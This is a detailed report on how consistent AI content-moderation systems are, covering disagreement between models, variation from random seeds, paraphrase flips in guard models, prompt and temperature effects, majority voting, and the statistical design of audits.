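Newer models agree more, at least when they get the same detailed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the written rules of the social network Bluesky, which cover many harms besides hate speech, and had them judge its posts. Human annotators considered 2.7 percent of 1,000 random posts unsafe. Based on their published precision and recall, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 flagged roughly 3 to 5 percent. With the same policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 7 percent, and Shieldstral, a guard model built to follow whatever policy it is given, flagged 34 percent.

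Two systems can flag similar shares of posts and still disagree about which ones to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of chatbot answers, ShieldGemma flagged 17 percent of the answers and WildGuard 20 percent, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.47. With those figures, the two models would agree on flagging about 10 or 11 of every 100 answers, and each would flag many that the other passed.

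Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, with an agreement of 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure like kappa that is more reliable when one label is much more common than the others. They disagreed about a crude post that mocked Christ and insulted the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christian sentiment, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it only rude. In other cases, Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 allowed it, citing an exception in the rules.

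Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.27, compared with 0.81 between the annotators on the full set of posts. The models had therefore mostly disagreed on posts that people also find hard to judge. Adding detailed rules to the prompt increased agreement between most pairs of models, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from gaps in the policy.

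A platform that compares two models only on easy sentences can miss how much they differ. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each dataset's own definition of hate speech. On HateCheck, which has the easier sentences, Sol scored 0.976 and Luna 0.974 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable texts. On HateXplain's posts from Twitter and Gab, Sol scored 0.776 and Luna 0.677.

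### Arbitrary treatment or different policies?

Fasching and Lelkes regard these disagreements as a threat to fairness. If one system flags a sentence and another passes it, the outcome for the user depends on which system the platform bought, and the platform may never disclose that. In the Annenberg School for Communication article, Lelkes says that private companies decide what people may say in public "without any consistent standard". Girón and colleagues similarly conclude that LLMs don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

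*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) argues that platforms and communities have different rules, so the same words may rightly get different decisions and no single boundary can be correct everywhere. For example, one of the definitions that Paschalides and colleagues compare excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. HateCheck's definition protects sex, race and sexual orientation without that exclusion. If two systems each follow a different one of these definitions, they should disagree about "Men are scum."

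Differences in policy can account for very large differences in how much systems flag. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent of the material, OpenAI's endpoint 2 percent and ShieldGemma 1 percent. About 90 percent of Llama Guard's flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Without that category, it would have flagged about 3 percent.

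In the factorial study, 51 of the 125 groups are defined by ideology, class, education, occupation or interests, none of which Meta's policy protects. A system that scores hostility towards "woke people" lower than hostility towards Christians may be making the same distinction. That distinction is harder to defend for the many sentences that call for extermination, which a platform would normally prohibit whatever the target.

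Other disagreements can't be explained by differences in policy. *Safety-Flag* includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Gemma 2 and an older Mistral model flagged it, but OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, passed it. OLMo 2 was wrong, because almost any hate speech policy protects disabled people from calls for exclusion.

Two systems may also disagree because one is stricter, which an auditor can test. If that is the only difference, the stricter system should flag everything the other flags, plus more. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) examined companies that rate news for advertisers and found that different tolerance for unsafe content didn't fully explain their disagreements. Two of the companies, IAS and Oracle, disagreed on 30 percent of the 329 articles that only they had rated.

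The policy argument also holds only if systems follow the policy they get. Paschalides and colleagues found that adding a dataset's definition to the prompt changed up to 28 percent of a model's verdicts. Agreement with the dataset's labels rose significantly in 29 percent of the comparisons and fell significantly in just as many. The labels may not follow the definitions perfectly, so this doesn't prove that the models misread the definitions. But a platform can't assume that putting a definition in the prompt will make a model agree with its own moderators.

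Fasching and Lelkes recommend industry standards and combining several models. Combining models could correct one system's odd mistakes, but if the models apply different definitions, a majority vote would produce a compromise that no platform had chosen. A platform could learn more by running the candidate systems on its own posts and reading the posts that get different verdicts. It can tell which system is wrong about a post if its policy gives a clear answer. Otherwise, the policy has to be rewritten before any system's verdict can be judged right or wrong.

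## How random seeds, rewording and repeated runs change a verdict

A platform with one system and a clear policy can still get different verdicts on the same message. The verdict may change when the developer retrains the model, a user rewords the post, or an engineer edits the prompt. Sometimes it changes when the platform submits the identical post twice.

### Forty models from one recipe

Training a classifier involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order in which the model processes the training posts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured the seed's effect in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa encoder 40 times on ToxiGen, changing only the seed, and discarded five models whose training error was more than 1.016 times that of a public classifier of the same design.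 The other 35 performed about equally well, so a developer would have had no good reason to prefer one of them.

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models give conflicting verdicts. Gomez and colleagues measured it in two ways:

- Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two of the models disagree.
- Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of models that disagree about a post, averaged over the posts.

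Across four datasets, arbitrariness was 34.2 percent and average pairwise disagreement was 8.3 percent. Gomez and colleagues compare the models to a judge who flips a coin in 34 percent of cases, but the two figures together show that the coin is heavily weighted. All the disagreement falls on the contested posts, so the average pairwise disagreement on those posts is 8.3 ÷ 34.2, or about 0.24. If a share *q* of the models dissents from the rest on a post, two models picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and

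$$2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx 0.24$$

On a typical contested post, then, about 14 percent of the models dissent, or 5 of the 35. (Some posts split the models evenly and others have a single dissenter. The 14 percent is what an even spread of the same disagreement would look like.)

Arbitrariness also grows with the number of models. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of dissenting on a fairly easy post. The chance of at least one conflict is 2 percent with two models, about 30 percent with 35 (1 − 0.99³⁵), and 63 percent with 100, even though any two models still disagree on only 2 percent of such posts.

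In a second experiment in the same study, 16 RoBERTa models trained on Jigsaw's comment data had an arbitrariness of 23.9 percent. Part of the gap between 34.2 and 23.9 percent could come from having fewer models. The pairwise figures, 8.3 and 6.9 percent, can be compared directly and are much closer together. They are also more useful to a platform, because they estimate the share of verdicts that would change if the developer retrained the model with a new seed, which is about one in twelve at 8.3 percent.

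The rate of conflicting verdicts would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because developers built several of the test datasets to be difficult. The public classifier's accuracy was only 58 percent on DynaHate and 64 percent on SBIC, and a model this inaccurate is likely to have many scores near the threshold. But even on ToxiGen, where the public classifier's accuracy was 83 percent, the models gave conflicting verdicts on 28.6 percent of the texts.

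Ambiguous posts explain some of the conflict. The models disagreed more about posts that had divided human annotators, although the training data didn't show which posts those were. But they also gave conflicting verdicts on posts that annotators had labelled unanimously.

The conflicts also varied with the group a post targeted. For models trained on ToxiGen, arbitrariness was about 35 percent for anti-LGBTQ speech and 30 percent for misogynist or misandrist speech. For those trained on Jigsaw's data, it was more than twice as high for racist speech as for misogynist or misandrist speech. Elsewhere in the paper the figures are 38 and 20 percent, slightly less than double, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Gomez and colleagues call these differences discriminatory. They may be right, but the posts weren't matched across groups, so other differences between the posts could also explain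 the gaps.

Gomez and colleagues argue that choosing verdicts by chance violates freedom of expression and procedural justice, even when the verdict is right. A user can't discover the problem by testing the deployed model, because it only shows up in comparison with other models the company could have deployed.

Chance affects human moderation too, since the verdict on a borderline post can depend on which reviewer gets it. But almost any reviewer would give the same verdict on a post that annotators labeled unanimously, so a model's inconsistency on those posts is much harder to excuse by comparison with human moderation.

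These encoders are far smaller than current LLMs. Guard models are fine-tuned in a similar way, so they probably have some of the same variation, though stronger pretraining may reduce it. When a platform prompts a general model instead, the company that trained the model has already chosen the training seed.

### Paraphrases that flip the label

A single model can also be inconsistent when a text is reworded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of two chatbot refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

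To measure how rewording flips verdicts, researchers used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen and then paraphrase each answer. The same model judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They gave the rest to three families of guard models: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. The texts were chatbot answers rather than social media posts.

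The judge was not very reliable. The two researchers tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, only 64 percent had a rating of at least 4. Its precision should be higher on the paraphrasing model's output, because that model was meant to preserve the meaning, whereas only about a quarter of the test pairs were rated that similar. Counting only the judge's most confident answers raised the precision to 83 percent but also meant rejecting most of the true paraphrases.

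In one published pair, Llama Guard gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a safety score of 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt, so the lower score may well be correct. Another pair is clearer evidence of a fault. A demand to shut mentally disabled people away from society scored 0.26, but a politer version that recommended separating them "for their own protection" scored 0.87.

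The label-flip rate in this study is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Like arbitrariness, it rises with the number of attempts, here the number of paraphrases. These are the rates in percent, grouped by the safety score of the original answer:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
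|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because those scores are close to the 0.5 threshold. The first column is more worrying, because rewording often gets a confidently flagged text past the filter.

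Some of these rates probably come from very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the counts, but 83.3 percent is 5 in 6, 35.7 percent is 5 in 14, and 60 percent could be 3 in 5. The last column must cover far more answers, because a rate of 0.06 percent is impossible with fewer than about 1,500. Most of the answers were therefore confidently safe and almost never flipped. The study's average for each model gives the three bands equal weight, so the larger Llama Guard averages 44.5 percent, even though the share of all answers that flipped was far lower.

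### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to fix the problem, without new human labels. Their method gives all paraphrases of an answer the same target score and trains the model to move each paraphrase's score towards it.

Using the average score as the target made the models change their verdicts less often, but partly because they rated nearly everything as safe, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore chose a more cautious target. If most paraphrases score low and a few score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, so the outliers move down. If a few score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th.

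With this method, the equal-weight flip rate, averaged over the six models, fell from 36.1 to 14.9 percent. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of labelled chatbot answers, rose by one to three percentage points for five models and barely changed for the sixth. ShieldGemma became much more consistent, but both sizes of the model were still only 49 percent accurate.

The training also made some verdicts less consistent, which the averages don't show. When Pinneri and Louizos split the answers at a score of 0.5 instead of into three bands, flips became rarer among unsafe-scored answers in every model but more common among safe-scored ones in five of the six. For the larger Llama Guard, the rate fell from 59.1 to 50.0 percent among unsafe-scored answers and rose from 0.54 to 1.59 percent among safe-scored ones. In a hypothetical sample of 50 unsafe-scored and 2,000 safe-scored answers, those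 rates would give about 40 flips before training and 57 after. A platform that receives mostly harmless text could therefore see more flips in total after training.

The gains carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legalese and pirate talk. Confidently unsafe answers flipped less often in all six models, but confidently safe ones flipped more often in three. In the larger Granite Guardian, the flip rate for confidently safe answers rose from 18.9 to 26.9 percent. Calibration worsened in both Granite models and improved in the other four.

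The flip rate within a score band can fall without any verdict changing. Dividing every logit by the same constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it. This correction cut the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50 to 3 percent, presumably because it moved many stable answers into that band. An auditor should therefore look at flips across the threshold that the platform uses.

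### Changing the definition in the prompt

Rewording the instructions can matter as much as rewording the post. Adding HateCheck's definition to a prompt changed some verdicts in the tests described earlier. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, went further and ran all 3,728 HateCheck sentences through two small LLMs under seven definitions. Four of them are shown here, with the number of errors on HateCheck's 1,165 acceptable and 2,563 hateful sentences:

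| Definition | Llama 3 8B: wrongly flagged | Llama 3 8B: missed | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrongly flagged | Qwen 2.5 7B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 501 | 84 | 361 | 133 |
| Restrictive, with exceptions for context | 424 | 179 | 264 | 183 |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 368 | 143 | 330 | 89 |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 544 | 53 | 249 | 469 |

Llama's accuracy was 84 percent under both the restrictive and the Croatian definition, but its errors were different. It wrongly flagged 120 more acceptable sentences under the Croatian definition and missed 126 more hateful ones under the restrictive definition. Its verdicts must therefore have differed on at least 246 sentences, or 6.6 percent of the total.

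An auditor needs to measure separately how often verdicts differ between prompts and how often each prompt's verdicts differ from the reference labels. Qwen's verdict changed with the definition for 20.2 percent of the sentences. It was correct under all seven definitions for 73.7 percent and wrong under all seven for 6.1 percent, and a test of consistency alone would count both groups as successes.

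The 20.2 percent is not all error either. Dragomir used HateCheck's labels for every definition, but the Croatian law covers only public incitement to violence or hatred, so a model that follows it could correctly pass an insult that HateCheck labels hateful. Of the 752 sentences on which Qwen's verdict varied, 193 were marked wrong only under the Croatian definition. Llama's results are harder to defend, because it flagged more acceptable sentences under that definition than under any other, and a narrower definition is no reason to flag more.

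In the thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) tested whether giving a model a definition makes its verdicts more stable. Santos simulated repeated runs by drawing 50 random verdicts for each HateCheck sentence from Llama 3 8B's probability for that sentence. Without a definition, two simulated runs disagreed on 4.2 percent of the sentences, compared with 4.8 percent with Reddit's rule and 6.6 percent with two articles of Bulgarian law.

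The effect is small, and it may partly reflect reasonable doubt. The first of the Bulgarian articles names only race, nationality and ethnic origin, so it may not cover a sentence about women.

### Output format, personas and language

The answer format affects verdicts too, as when GPT-4o rated benign comments from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no.

A platform's software also has to convert the model's reply into a verdict, and that step can make a large difference to the results. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen chatbot conversations for harm. Between two rounds of testing, the measured detection rate of the guard model ThinkGuard rose by more than nine percentage points, which the researchers attribute to a change in how their own software interpreted its replies. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a usable verdict on an average of only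 1,124 of 1,400 prompts. On the rest, it refused in writing, gave an incomplete or unreadable reply, or returned an error, and a platform has to decide whether to treat each of those outcomes as "flag" or "pass".

Prompts often tell a model what role to play. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models 16 personas based on the Myers-Briggs personality types, then asked them whether posts were hate speech. The verdicts differed between personas, and random sampling can't explain the differences because the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely answer.

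Qwen 2.5 7B gave different verdicts under the ESFP and ENFP personas on 63 percent of about 20,600 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive. The two personas differ in one of the four personality traits. Under ESFP, the model flagged every tweet, because the logit for "Yes" was always higher than the logit for "No". The 63 percent is therefore the share it passed under ENFP, where most scores were close to the boundary. Verdicts under other pairs of personas differed much less often, and for one pair they differed on only 8 percent of the tweets.

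To test which persona is more accurate, Yuan and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the annotators' labels. On a dataset containing only posts that annotators from five countries had judged hateful, Mistral's Ministral 8B often missed 70 percent or more. It had the highest error rate of the four models under every persona, so the choice of persona was not the main cause of its errors.

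The result is a reason for caution about system prompts that describe the moderator's character as well as the policy. However, these models are small, and platforms are unlikely to give a moderation model a personality type.

The evidence on language is less direct because it concerns how LLMs moderate their own replies, not how they classify posts. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models, through connections in 12 countries. The models gave evasive or partial replies to 14.3 percent of queries in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. Location also seemed to matter. For German political statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld or softened its replies at a 45 percent higher rate when the connection came from India than from Germany.

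Those gaps could have several causes, including weaker training in Zulu, imperfect translation and rules that depend on the user's country. If similar differences affect classification, a translated post could get a different verdict from the original. An auditor could test this directly by translating HateCheck sentences, having native speakers check the translations, and comparing the verdicts on the two versions.

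### Why temperature zero is not enough

An LLM that writes its verdict normally chooses each token at random, according to its calculated probabilities. In the first example in this report, "Yes" had a probability of 0.60. If the model samples its answer, it flags that post 60 percent of the time, and two runs disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. The software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the likeliest token more strongly. At zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest logit. (A system that calculates its score directly from the logits, as ShieldGemma can, doesn't need to sample at all.)

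Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's verdicts more repeatable, but it can also change the error rate. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 hateful posts, sampling flags about 30, while temperature zero flags none. This may explain why ShieldGemma's detection rate on users' prompts was 6.5 percentage points lower after Waibl and colleagues explicitly set its temperature to zero.

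Even at a temperature of zero, the logits can vary slightly between runs, because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. LLMs keep more digits but perform billions of such operations.

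The order of operations can change because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. According to *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), the mix of incoming traffic can lead the software to use different routines for the same calculation. The resulting errors are tiny, so they change a verdict only if the logits for the two answers are almost equal.

Users can't set the temperature to zero on some reasoning models. *M-GATE*, a language benchmark, notes that some reject the setting. DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Given the same question twice in that study, the model reached the same final answer through different reasoning.

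### How often identical requests get different verdicts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 LLMs choose the safer of two chatbot answers, then repeated the whole test at temperature zero. One model changed none of its choices, while GPT-4o changed 3.1 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 5.7 percent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied LLMs that evaluate answers in general, not just for safety. Lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. That test used 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never flipped on 22 of them.

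Santos found that repeated runs of Llama 3 8B on the hate speech test HateCheck matched only 98.2 percent of the time, although the model always chose the most likely answer. Processing the sentences in batches of 32 removed the mismatches. This is consistent with the explanation about batching, because Santos controlled what went into each batch, whereas a customer of a commercial provider doesn't.

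A stable average can hide changes to individual verdicts. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, up to 5.7 percent of the choices changed, but the share of comparisons that each chatbot won moved by no more than 0.6 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Waibl and colleagues ran most of their systems five times and found that accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point. They call this variation negligible, which is fair for ranking systems, but the accuracy figures don't show how many individual verdicts changed. They also excluded borderline content, where verdicts are most likely to flip.

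### When the provider changes the system

A system that gives identical answers today may give different ones in six months. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. On users' prompts, the detection rates of 17 of the 22 systems were within two percentage points of their earlier figures, and the rate for OpenAI's moderation endpoint had changed by only 0.1 points.

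Most, but not all, of the larger changes came from the researchers' own software and settings. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged 20.3 percent of harmless prompts, up from 16.0 percent. Its detection rate for harmful chatbot answers also rose, by 7.8 percentage points, and the researchers think the vendor had probably updated it. The detection rate for harmful prompts fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 points for GPT-5-nano, and the researchers couldn't identify why. Both models ran with random sampling, but their detection rates varied far less than that across the five new runs.

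A drop of 4.3 points on 1,100 harmful prompts means about 47 more misses. More verdicts than that could have changed, because newly caught prompts would offset some of the new misses.

Customers can often request a specific version of a model, but the provider can still change the hardware, the software that runs the model or any extra filters. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek gave evasive or partial replies at a 15.2 percent higher rate when they ran it themselves than when they used the company's service. The cause may be the setup or a difference between the versions, and an outside customer would struggle to tell which.

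### What a majority vote can fix

Running several models and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of chance. Consider a contested post on which each newly trained model has a 14 percent chance of dissenting. A platform that uses one model has a 14 percent chance of getting the minority verdict. With five models trained on different seeds, at least three would have to dissent:

$$10(0.14)^3(0.86)^2 + 5(0.14)^4(0.86) + (0.14)^5 \approx 0.022$$

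The chance falls to about 2 percent. For a post that splits the models evenly, the chance stays at 50 percent no matter how many models vote. Repeating the same request to one model and taking the majority verdict can likewise settle a 70–30 split but not a tie.

A majority vote makes the usual verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. If 86 percent of the models wrongly flag a harmless post, a majority vote among five of them chosen at random will wrongly flag it 98 percent of the time.

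Using models from different companies can help if they make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this with irrelevant changes to chatbot answers. When two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, nine of the 11 models tended to call the apologetic one safer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the apologetic answer's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The order of the two answers also affected many models, but some favoured the first and others the second.

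The two researchers then built three juries that decided by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. This jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant changes than most individual models, though apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. It agreed with human annotators about as well as the best individual model did. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the jurors using results from the same data they tested the jury on.

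Moderation models share errors too, so the four LLMs that all called "You are human garbage" hate speech would give the same verdict if they voted as a jury. Voting across prompts can't correct shared errors either. Qwen misclassified 228 HateCheck sentences, most of them counter-speech, under all seven of Dragomir's definitions, so no vote among those prompts could correct them.

A platform can also send a post to a human reviewer when the models' votes split. This is a sensible way to find posts whose verdict depends on chance, but it misses errors that all the models make. If they all wrongly flag "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful", no reviewer sees the post unless the user appeals.

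## How to design an audit and read its results

A verdict can change because of chance, wording, the group a post names, the policy or an update to the model. An audit has to separate these causes, and it helps to rule out the simplest ones first. Suppose a platform prompts an LLM to enforce a hate speech rule that protects women, Muslims and other groups but lets users quote slurs to condemn them. Users complain that the system leaves up attacks on women and removes posts that report abuse.

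### Seven steps, in order

1. Fix the policy and the system. The auditor records the exact rule, prompt, model version, temperature and threshold, and decides in advance which verdict the rule requires for each test sentence. Otherwise an update or an unclear rule could explain any later difference.
2. Send identical posts several times. The share of verdicts that change is the system's noise.
3. Reword the posts without changing their meaning. This measures how often an edit of any kind changes a verdict.
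4. Swap the identity terms. If verdicts change more often than they did after neutral rewording, or mostly in one direction, noise and general sensitivity to wording can't be the whole explanation.
5. Keep a sensitive word and vary its use, from attack to quotation to a report of abuse. If the system flags every version, it is probably responding to the word and ignoring its use.
6. Give the same sentences to other systems. If only the audited system gets a sentence wrong, the fault is probably in that system. If they all do, the sentence may be hard or its label may be wrong.
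7. Have people judge a sample of real posts. This shows whether the faults matter in practice, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test.

The order matters because each result is the baseline for a later one. Suppose the auditor runs the swaps first and finds that 21 of 421 templates, or 5 percent, get a different verdict when "Muslims" replaces "women". If neutral rewording changes 4 percent of verdicts, most of those 21 changes could come from editing the text at all rather than from bias.

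The direction of the changes can then show whether they are random. Random changes should go against each group about equally often. If 19 of the 21 went against women, the probability of at least that many doing so by chance would be about 1 in 9,000.

The early steps also cost little, since they need no human judges once the expected verdicts are fixed. An auditor may still want to read a few hundred real posts before starting, to choose which words and groups to test. The last step should use different posts, because the auditor designed the tests around the first ones.

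### Templates, edited pairs and real posts

| Test material | What it holds constant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, such as "I hate [group]" | Everything except the group | Context, sarcasm, hate specific to one group, and how common each kind of sentence is |
| Edited pairs, a real text and a slightly changed copy | Topic, style and most of the wording | Unintended changes, and kinds of post that nobody chose to edit |
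| A random sample of real posts | Nothing, but each kind of post appears as often as it does on the platform | Causes, because posts about different groups differ in many ways, and rare kinds of hate |

When people edit texts to make test pairs, they often change too little or too much. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song gave their four LLMs 2,438 pairs of film reviews. Crowdworkers had made each pair by reversing a review's opinion with minimal edits. All four models misjudged the same 170 texts, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such text on average. Nearly half were negative reviews that workers had made positive, and the models gave leftover negativity or sarcasm as reasons. The models may have been marked wrong on some of these texts because the edit hadn't fully reversed the opinion.

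A common statistic for pairs, the share in which a system gets both texts right, adds very little to the separate accuracy figures for each text. DeepSeek was right about 95.5 percent of the original reviews and 92.0 percent of the edited ones. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right in 87.9 percent of pairs (0.955 × 0.920), and the actual figure was 87.7 percent. A more useful measure is the number of pairs whose verdict changed when it shouldn't have, broken down by the direction of the change.

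### How precise a flip rate is

The 421 templates are a sample of all the similar sentences that an auditor could have written. With a flip rate of 5 percent, the usual 95 percent interval is

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{421}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.02$$

The rate for similar templates could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7 percent, so a second system with a rate of 6 percent isn't clearly worse. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many templates.

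The formula should use the number of independent tests. The 421 HateCheck templates produce 2,947 sentences, and using that number would shrink the margin to 0.8 points, but the seven versions of each template aren't independent. Even separate templates may not be independent. Hy4's errors had a correlation of 0.55 on pairs of HateCheck sentences that should get the same label, such as a sentence and its misspelled copy.

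The formula is also unreliable for rare events. MiniMax gave conflicting verdicts on 3 of 325 hateful templates, and Wang and Song report an interval of 0.0 to 2.2 percent, calculated by repeatedly resampling the templates. The rate cannot be zero, since three conflicts occurred, and an exact calculation gives an interval of about 0.2 to 2.7 percent. An auditor who finds no flips in 421 templates can only conclude that the rate is probably below 3/421, or 0.7 percent.

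### False gaps from testing many groups

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely it is that one of them shows a gap by chance. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, calculate this risk for a platform that runs a statistical check separately for each policy area, market and language. If each check has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is

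$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

for 20 checks, and 92 percent for 100.

Wang and Song compared seven groups across four models, which makes 28 comparisons for missed hate speech and another 28 for wrongly flagged sentences. Even if there were no real gaps, we would expect one or two of the 95 percent intervals in each set to exclude zero by chance. GLM's excess false positives for Black people could easily be one of these cases, because the interval only just excluded zero. Hy4's gap for women is far too large to explain by chance.

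The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 28 comparisons, each interval becomes about 60 percent wider. The gaps for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek would remain statistically significant, but GLM's smaller gap would not.

That correction is arguably too strict for the result on women, because tests of older classifiers had already found the same gap. An auditor who uses earlier evidence to name one group in advance is testing a prediction rather than searching seven groups for a difference. Without such evidence, the auditor can search half the templates for gaps and use the other half to test any that appear.

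### Why most flags can be wrong

A system can do very well on a test suite and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1 percent of posts are hateful, and the system has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Of 100,000 posts, 1,000 are hateful and the system flags 900 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 acceptable posts, so its precision is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 1{,}980} \approx 0.31$$

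If 1 percent of posts are hateful, fewer than one in three flags is correct. On HateCheck, where 69 percent of the sentences are hateful, the same two error rates give a precision of 99 percent. The 1 percent assumption is realistic, and slightly above the share in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of English tweets.

To reach 90 percent precision on these posts with the same recall, the system would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent. HateCheck is too small to confirm a rate that low, because the system would wrongly flag only about one of its 1,165 acceptable sentences.

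Precision is fairly easy to measure on a platform. If people judge 1,000 randomly chosen flags, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure, because the 100 missed posts are scattered among the 97,120 that the system left up. A random 1,000 of those will contain about one hateful post. If the judges find one, the estimated recall is 90 percent, but it is 76 percent if they find three and 100 percent if they find none.

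An auditor can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from unflagged posts that the system was unsure about, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On HateCheck, MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its errors, so a search among its less confident verdicts would miss most of them.

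### Whose judgement is the reference

All these rates depend on the labels that the auditor treats as correct. Suppose 40 percent of qualified people would call a certain post hateful. A panel of five still has about a 32 percent chance of producing a majority for "hateful". Another panel could easily reverse the label and so change the system's score on that post. HateCheck mostly avoids this problem by leaving out templates that divided its annotators. The remaining sentences are easier than many real posts, so accuracy on them probably overstates accuracy on real posts.

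A majority label can also hide a consistent disagreement between groups. If three Muslim annotators call a post about Muslims hateful and seven other annotators don't, the label is "acceptable", and a system that passes the post is counted as correct. Across hundreds of posts with the same split, the system can have perfect accuracy by the majority's standard while missing everything that the Muslim annotators consider hateful.

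In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that a measuring tool should preserve such disagreement among annotators and report it by the annotators' identity and the group targeted. An auditor can do this by calculating error rates separately for each set of annotators. Each group needs enough annotators, because three people can't represent all Muslims, and members of one community often disagree with each other, as they did about reclaimed slurs.

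Who should judge depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. To find out whether a system follows a platform's rule, an auditor should use judges who know the rule well and can't see the system's verdict. If the question is whether the rule protects the people it is meant to, the auditor has to ask them. A system can follow its policy faithfully and still fail those people, in which case changing the model wouldn't help.

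Judges trained by the platform may misread the policy in the same way as the system does, and the audit will then count the shared mistakes as correct. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this inflates measured precision and also reduces the number of successful appeals, so neither figure reveals the problem. Having outsiders judge part of the sample is a sensible check.

Written instructions for annotators can also differ from the definition they are supposed to apply. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that annotators could apply the label if either condition was met. Perspective therefore learned a broader concept of toxicity than the published definition describes.

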